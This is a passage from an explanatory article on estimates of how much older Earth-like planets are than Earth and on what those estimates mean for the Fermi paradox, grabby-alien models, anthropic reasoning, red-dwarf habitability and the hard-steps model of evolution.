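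| Source | What it covers | Share older than Earth or the Sun | Average age compared with Earth or the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineweaver | Earth-like planets of Sun-like stars, universe | 74 ± 9% | 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older |
| Lineweaver and colleagues, with time for evolution | Suitable stars, Milky Way | about 75% | about 1 billion years older |
| Lineweaver and colleagues, without it | Suitable stars, Milky Way | about 30% | about 1 billion years younger |
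| Legassick | Suitable stars, Milky Way | about 77% | 2.4 billion years older |
| Behroozi and Peeples | Earth-like planets, universe and Milky Way | about 80% | not given |
| Zackrisson and colleagues | Rocky planets of Sun-like stars, universe | not given | 2.8 billion years older |

The 2016 paper also gives an average age of 1.7 ± 0.2 billion years for planets on our past light cone, meaning planets as they were when the light now reaching us left them. A planet whose light has traveled for 8 billion years counts as 8 billion years younger than it is now. This average age is almost 3 billion years less than Earth's. It is easy to confuse with the 1.8 billion years in Lineweaver's paper, which is an estimate of how much older Earth-like planets are than Earth on average.

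Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, also counted planets along the light cone. They made nearly the same assumptions about planet formation but took the metallicities of galaxies from observation. They estimated about 10^18 habitable Earths, a few times 10^17 of them older than ours. That share is not comparable with the 74% either, because we see distant planets as they were when they were younger.

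### Giant planets destroy fewer Earths than assumed

Later surveys confirm that giant planets are more common around metal-rich stars, but they do not support the 95% rate that Lineweaver used for stars above [Fe/H] = 0.4. That figure depended on very few stars, because his whole sample had only 32 host stars.

Zackrisson and colleagues used a formula fitted to a later survey, which for a star of the Sun's mass is

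chance of a close giant = 0.07 × 10^(1.8 × [Fe/H])

This gives 7% at the Sun's metallicity, close to the 2001 value, but only 37% at [Fe/H] = 0.4. It covers giants with orbits under two years, a narrower range than Lineweaver's. *Small Planets in the Galactic Context* (2019) reports about 24% for stars above [Fe/H] = 0.25, counting only orbits under 100 days.

Replacing 95% with 37% raises P_HE at [Fe/H] = 0.4 from 0.03 to 0.39 and moves the peak of the curve from 0.135 to about 0.4. But this matters little for the universe as a whole, because few stars are so rich in metals. Zackrisson and colleagues found that close giants had removed only about 10% of the rocky planets of Sun-like stars, and they thought even that was probably too high.

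Later evidence agrees well with the 2001 curve at the metal-poor end. *Searching For Transiting Planets Around Halo Stars. II* (2021) describes a search of 11,125 stars that found no hot Jupiters, which limits their average frequency to less than about 0.2%.

Lineweaver also counted giant planets that may not destroy Earth-like ones. *The Metallicity Dimension of the Super Earth-Cold Jupiter Correlation* (2023) examines metal-rich, Sun-like stars with close-orbiting super-Earths (rocky planets somewhat larger than Earth). About 39% of these stars also have a distant giant, compared with at most 20% of metal-rich stars in general. Some giants that orbit at one to three times the Earth-Sun distance may therefore coexist with small planets instead of destroying them. However, these super-Earths orbit much closer to their stars than the habitable zone, so their survival does not show that an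 Earth farther out would survive.

Some support remains for a decline at high metallicity. In the simulations of *The New Generation Planetary Population Synthesis (NGPPS) VIII* (2025), small planets become more common as metallicity rises to about [Fe/H] = 0.1, then less common above that, mainly because larger planets disturb them.

### Small planets around metal-poor and old stars

Lineweaver's assumption that the chance of producing Earths rises linearly with metallicity is less well supported. His line rises eightfold between [Fe/H] = −0.4 and 0.4, but *Exoplanets Across Galactic Stellar Populations with PLATO* (2024) cites a nearly constant frequency of super-Earths on orbits of 10 to 100 days over that range. For stars smaller than the Sun, *An Increase in Small-planet Occurrence with Metallicity for Late-type Dwarf Stars* (2020) reports that rocky planets are only 1.3 times as common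 around the metal-rich half of the sample as around the metal-poor half.

Below that range, the frequency seems to drop sharply. *The First Evidence of a Host Star Metallicity Cut-off* (2024) uses a catalog of about 110,000 metal-poor stars observed by the TESS space telescope. Extrapolating from earlier surveys, the team expected to find 68 super-Earths but found none, according to the magazine Eos. The team concluded that super-Earths form only around stars with at least 32% of the Sun's metallicity. The published version gives an upper limit of 1.67% for the share of stars with [Fe/H] between −0.75 and −0.5 that have super-Earths.

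A constant planet frequency above the cutoff raises the average age because it adds planets around moderately metal-poor stars, many of which are old. The cutoff itself lowers the average by removing planets around the most metal-poor stars. It would also lower the 2016 averages, because Zackrisson and colleagues assumed the full number of planets around stars with as little as 6% of the Sun's metals. However, the cutoff applies to super-Earths on short orbits, and smaller planets on wider orbits may form with less metal.

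Old stars also seem to have fewer small planets than their metallicity would suggest. *On the Formation of Planets in the Milky Way's Thick Disk* (2024) cites a survey of planets with orbits of up to about 40 days, in which super-Earths were about 50% less common around stars of the old thick disk than around thin-disk stars. The lower iron content of thick-disk stars accounted for a reduction of only 14%. *A Sample of Thick-Disk Stars Hosting Hot Jupiters* (2026) suggests that other elements, such as magnesium and silicon, may also matter.

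Even a large shortage of older planets would not make most Earth-like planets younger than Earth. Removing half of the planets older than Earth from the 2001 estimate would leave 37 older planets for every 26 younger ones, so 59% would still be older. Some small planets also formed very early. Behroozi and Peeples mention a star about 11 billion years old that has Earth-like planets. *Are We There Yet?* cites a study in which fast-moving stars, which tend to be old, had fewer planets of 1 to 4 Earth radii but more planets slightly smaller than Earth.

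Sayeed, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Exoplanet Occurrence Rate with Age for FGK Stars in Kepler*, studied 235 planets and planet candidates around stars between 1.5 and 8 billion years old. They found no significant change in how common planets are with stellar age, apart from a weak decline among low-mass, metal-rich stars. They included only planets with orbits of 100 days or less, so the result may not hold for orbits as wide as Earth's.

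The stars' ages are also uncertain. Sayeed and colleagues estimated each star's age once from its brightness and color and once from its rotation. The two estimates typically differed by 1.8 billion years, as much as the average age difference Lineweaver estimated between Earth-like planets and Earth.

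## What do the two estimates change in arguments about alien civilizations?

The 10% figure changes almost nothing in these arguments, because a factor of ten is much smaller than the uncertainty about how often life begins. The 1.8-billion-year figure matters more because it affects whether other civilizations have had time to reach us, but the conclusions still depend mostly on how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, whether small stars can host it, and what we can infer from our own existence.

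### A head start of 1.8 billion years

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the large number of old planets where life could have begun and the absence of any sign of aliens. In *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, Ćirković used Lineweaver's estimates of planet ages to strengthen the paradox. He reasoned that if life elsewhere develops at Earth's pace, other civilizations should be 1.8 billion years older than ours on average, and some perhaps 3 billion years older. For comparison, even the simplest multicellular creatures had not yet appeared on Earth 1 billion years ago. Ćirković applied the average to planets in the galactic habitable zone, although Lineweaver had calculated it for the whole universe.

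The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years wide, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take 10 million years to cross it. A head start of 1.8 billion years leaves time for 180 crossings. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) allows slow ships about 100 million years, which still leaves time for 18 crossings.

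The problem remains even if we use ages for the Milky Way alone. In the version of the 2004 model that gives the lower average age, about 30% of suitable stars are still older than the Sun. One early civilization that spread would be enough to create the problem, so the ages of the oldest planets matter more than the average age.

One reply is that an older planet need not have life, let alone a civilization. Another, which Ćirković favored, is that catastrophes, possibly gamma-ray bursts, may have delayed life everywhere. In his example, complex life had a one-in-a-million chance of arising on a suitable planet until 1 billion years ago, and has had a 90% chance since. If civilizations stay detectable for 100,000 years, the galaxy would have about 45 of them today. Averaging the chance over the galaxy's whole history would give only 3.6.

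Those 45 civilizations would all be roughly as old as ours, so none would have had a long head start. A weakness of this explanation is that it requires us to be living at a special moment in the galaxy's history. It also does less to explain the absence of visitors from other galaxies, because gamma-ray bursts are more common in some types of galaxy than in others and are unlikely to have stopped holding life back everywhere at once.

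### Why the 10% hardly matters

If civilizations could arise only inside the galactic habitable zone, the 10% figure would cut the number of candidate stars tenfold. The real reduction is smaller, because about a third of the promising systems in the 2004 model lie outside the zone.

The uncertainty about the origin of life is far larger than a tenfold cut in the number of stars. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) reproduces a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before considering the evidence, that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord published in 2018. In that prior, the number of times life is likely to begin on a suitable planet has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A tenfold cut is one order of magnitude, or a fiftieth of that standard deviation.

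### An empty sky and a crowded universe

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden estimated how much of the universe other civilizations will already hold by the time ours could reach it. Tristan Cook later got a similar main result in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*.

Finnveden took the formation rate of Earth-like planets from Lineweaver's 2001 paper. Because planets need metals, their formation peaks about 2 billion years after star formation does. Finnveden describes the chance of forming an Earth-like planet as rising with the logarithm of a star's metal content, but in Lineweaver's paper it rises linearly with the metal content itself. Finnveden's footnote gives only the two ends of the range, so it is unclear which version he used. At the Sun's metal content, a logarithmic rise would give a chance of 0.63 instead of Lineweaver's 0.23. It would also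 give metal-poor stars a higher chance of forming Earth-like planets, which would make these planets form earlier, but Finnveden also tested much larger changes in timing.

He assumed that a civilization takes about 4.55 billion years to appear, give or take 1 billion, and then spreads between galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Let f be the share of Earth-like planets that produce such a civilization, and N the number of planets from which one could have reached us by now. The chance that none has arrived is

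(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

This makes large values of f very unlikely. To rule out very small values, Finnveden used the self-indication assumption, under which we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. A hypothesis then gains weight in proportion to the number of observers like us it implies. A hypothesis in which life is ten times as common implies ten times as many such observers, so it gets ten times the weight.

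Multiplying the two effects shows where the balance falls, if the prior gives each order of magnitude of f about the same probability:

| Expected number of arrivals by now (fN) | Chance of an empty sky | Relative weight after both effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

The weight peaks where fN is 1, so civilizations are probably about as common as they can be without our having seen any. The 10% figure therefore doesn't change the estimated number of civilizations in a given volume of space. With a tenth as many planets, f would have to be ten times larger to keep fN at 1.

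Finnveden then simulated the spread of civilizations through a region containing about 400 billion galaxies. On average, other civilizations colonized about 95% of the reachable universe before ships from Earth could arrive. Of the 5% that Earth reached first, others would eventually have taken 64% if Earth had never sent ships, and 36% would have stayed empty.

Timing affects the 64% figure, but not dramatically. The figure falls to 49% if there is no delay for metals to build up and civilizations evolve within 4.55 billion years. It rises to 81% if the delay is 4 billion years and civilizations take longer to evolve than ours did. An error of about a billion years in Lineweaver's ages would therefore not overturn the result. Slower ships that never regain lost speed lower the figure to 51%.

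Finnveden concluded that if alien civilizations are as valuable as ours, preventing human extinction is worth only 36% as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe, because others would fill most of the space anyway. Improving the future that humanity creates, for example by aligning AI with good values, keeps its full value. If alien civilizations do more harm than good, preventing extinction becomes more valuable instead.

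The self-indication assumption is contested. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we cannot infer from our existence how often life begins, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did. Baak and Snoek disagree and compare the origin of life to a coin toss. They argue that someone who sees a coin land heads many times should still ask how likely that run was beforehand, even though it has already happened. On this basis they rule out, at 95% confidence, any model that predicts fewer than 0.051 communicating civilizations in the observable universe. In their version of the 2018 calculation, this reduces the share of cases with fewer than one expected civilization from 26% to 2.4%.

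Their limit depends on counting only the observable universe. If space continues far beyond it, life could be much rarer and a civilization like ours would still probably arise somewhere.

### A late planet and an early civilization

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reached a similar picture by asking why humanity appeared so soon. They grant that many studies of habitability find our date fairly ordinary. But all except one of those studies, they say, leave out the effect of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The origin of life may be one. If a civilization requires n hard steps, its chance of appearing within a time T is

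P ∝ T^n

Lineweaver's average Earth-like planet is 6.4 billion years old, while Earth is about 4.6 billion years old. The extra 1.8 billion years make success 1.4 times as likely if there is one hard step, 2.7 times as likely if there are three, and about 7 times as likely if there are six.

The extra time helps only if the planet stays habitable. Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth can support complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, so an exact twin of Earth that was 1.8 billion years older would no longer support it. Planets of smaller, longer-lived stars benefit most. If a civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce one.

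Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps from the gaps in Earth's history. When all the hard steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the window. Earth's total window is about 5.4 billion years, so a final gap of 1.1 billion years suggests about four steps. The 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggests about twelve. They chose six as a cautious middle value.

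With six steps, fewer than 11% of all civilizations would appear as early as ours, even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If planets around the smallest stars stay habitable for trillions of years, the share is below 1%. These calculations assume that the formation of habitable stars peaked 12 billion years after the big bang. In Lineweaver's estimate, the average Earth-like planet formed much earlier, at about 7.4 billion years, but moving the peak to 4 or 8 billion years makes humanity only modestly less early.

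Although Earth is estimated to have formed late among the planets that exist now, humanity may still be early among all the civilizations that could ever arise. Many small stars will outlast the Sun by trillions of years, and most Earth-like planets may not have formed yet.

Hanson and colleagues explain this earliness with "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last a long time, visibly change the space they hold and stop others from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilization that sees no sign of others must have appeared before then, and our date is ordinary among such civilizations.

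"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. At that speed, they would already have reached most places from which they could be seen, and would have prevented us from evolving there.

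### Cook's critique and Hanson's reply

Cook tested this argument with several ways of reasoning from our existence. Under the self-indication assumption, he found a chance of less than 0.1% that we are alone in the observable universe. He also used the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group. When he limited the group to civilizations that have not yet expanded, the chance rose to about 85%. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the same assumption and group but reached the opposite conclusion.

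The difference comes mainly from long-lived planets. If red dwarfs cannot support advanced life, few civilizations will arise in the distant future and ours is not especially early, so no deadline is needed. Cook's calculation strongly favored this explanation. When he assumed that planets can stay habitable for 30 billion years or more, the chance that we are alone fell to 59%, or to 40% if he also allowed that we might have overlooked distant aliens.

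Cook also objected that Hanson and colleagues had compared us with two different groups. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, and humanity is not particularly early among civilizations on those planets. When they claimed that humanity is early, they compared us with civilizations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. In that larger group, our appearance on a short-lived planet is evidence against many hard steps.

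Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, that this holds only if there is no deadline for civilizations to appear. If grabby civilizations prevent others from appearing in the distant future, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage, and many hard steps are compatible with our appearing here. He added that Cook's priors favored few hard steps and short habitable lifetimes. In Cook's main prior, the longest habitable lifetime has a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

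The choice of prior explains only part of the disagreement. Cook got broadly similar results when he spread his priors much more evenly over both quantities. But Hanson is right that a deadline can also explain our early date. We therefore can't tell which explanation is correct from that date alone, though evidence about red dwarfs could settle it.

### Can red dwarfs host observers?

Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, argues that red dwarfs probably cannot produce observers. If they often did, it would be surprising that we exist so early and orbit a yellow star, since red dwarfs are more numerous and last far longer. The odds against coincidence are about 1,600 to 1, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Red dwarf stars are unlikely to host planets with advanced life*. Kipping's most cautious limit excludes stars below 0.34 times the Sun's mass at roughly 95% confidence, but it does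 not exclude heavier red dwarfs.

There is also evidence that the smallest stars are poorly suited to animal life. Astronomy's *Animal life unlikely around a third of stars in the galaxy* describes calculations that an Earth-like planet orbiting TRAPPIST-1, a very small red dwarf, would receive less than 1% of the light that Earth gets for oxygen-producing photosynthesis.

Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* is Hanson's reply to earlier criticism from Kipping. He thinks ocean worlds, which are common, could avoid many of the problems red dwarfs cause. An ocean could shield life from flares, but it would not make up for the missing light. Hanson also conceded that it is modestly surprising that we orbit a star as large as the Sun.

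A deadline only partly removes the surprise that we orbit a Sun-like star rather than a red dwarf. It cancels the advantage of red dwarfs' longer lives, but by the estimates Cook used, the observable universe still has about 50 times as many rocky planets around red dwarfs as around Sun-like stars. If all those planets were equally suitable, most civilizations would orbit red dwarfs even with a deadline. This favors Kipping's explanation, though it doesn't explain why we see no alien civilizations. Kipping suggests that civilizations like ours almost never become grabby, which Hanson considers implausible and bad news for our future.

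### Do hard steps exist?

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable, for example by accumulating oxygen. They also question whether transitions that seem to have happened only once were so unlikely. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving recognizable fossils, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space and resources. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

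If they are right, the power law no longer applies, and trillions of extra years around a red dwarf may add few civilizations. Humanity would then look much less early. But the Fermi paradox's assumption that other civilizations had a head start would become harder to dismiss, because suitable older planets would tend to have produced civilizations long before ours.

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) argues for fewer hard steps but accepts that the environment caused long delays. For example, oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. Allowing 1.5 billion years for such delays reduces his best estimate from four hard steps to two or three, including the emergence of humans. If the same delays apply elsewhere, an extra 1.8 billion years would make a civilization about 2.5 to 4 times as likely,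 compared with 7 times for six steps and no delays.

Astronomers may be able to test these views with telescopes. Watson considers oxygen-producing photosynthesis a likely hard step, so he expects astronomers to find almost no planets with oxygen-rich air like Earth's. If there are no hard steps, such air should be common on planets that have had life for long enough. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for it together with methane. The two gases react with each other, so they persist together only if something keeps replenishing them.
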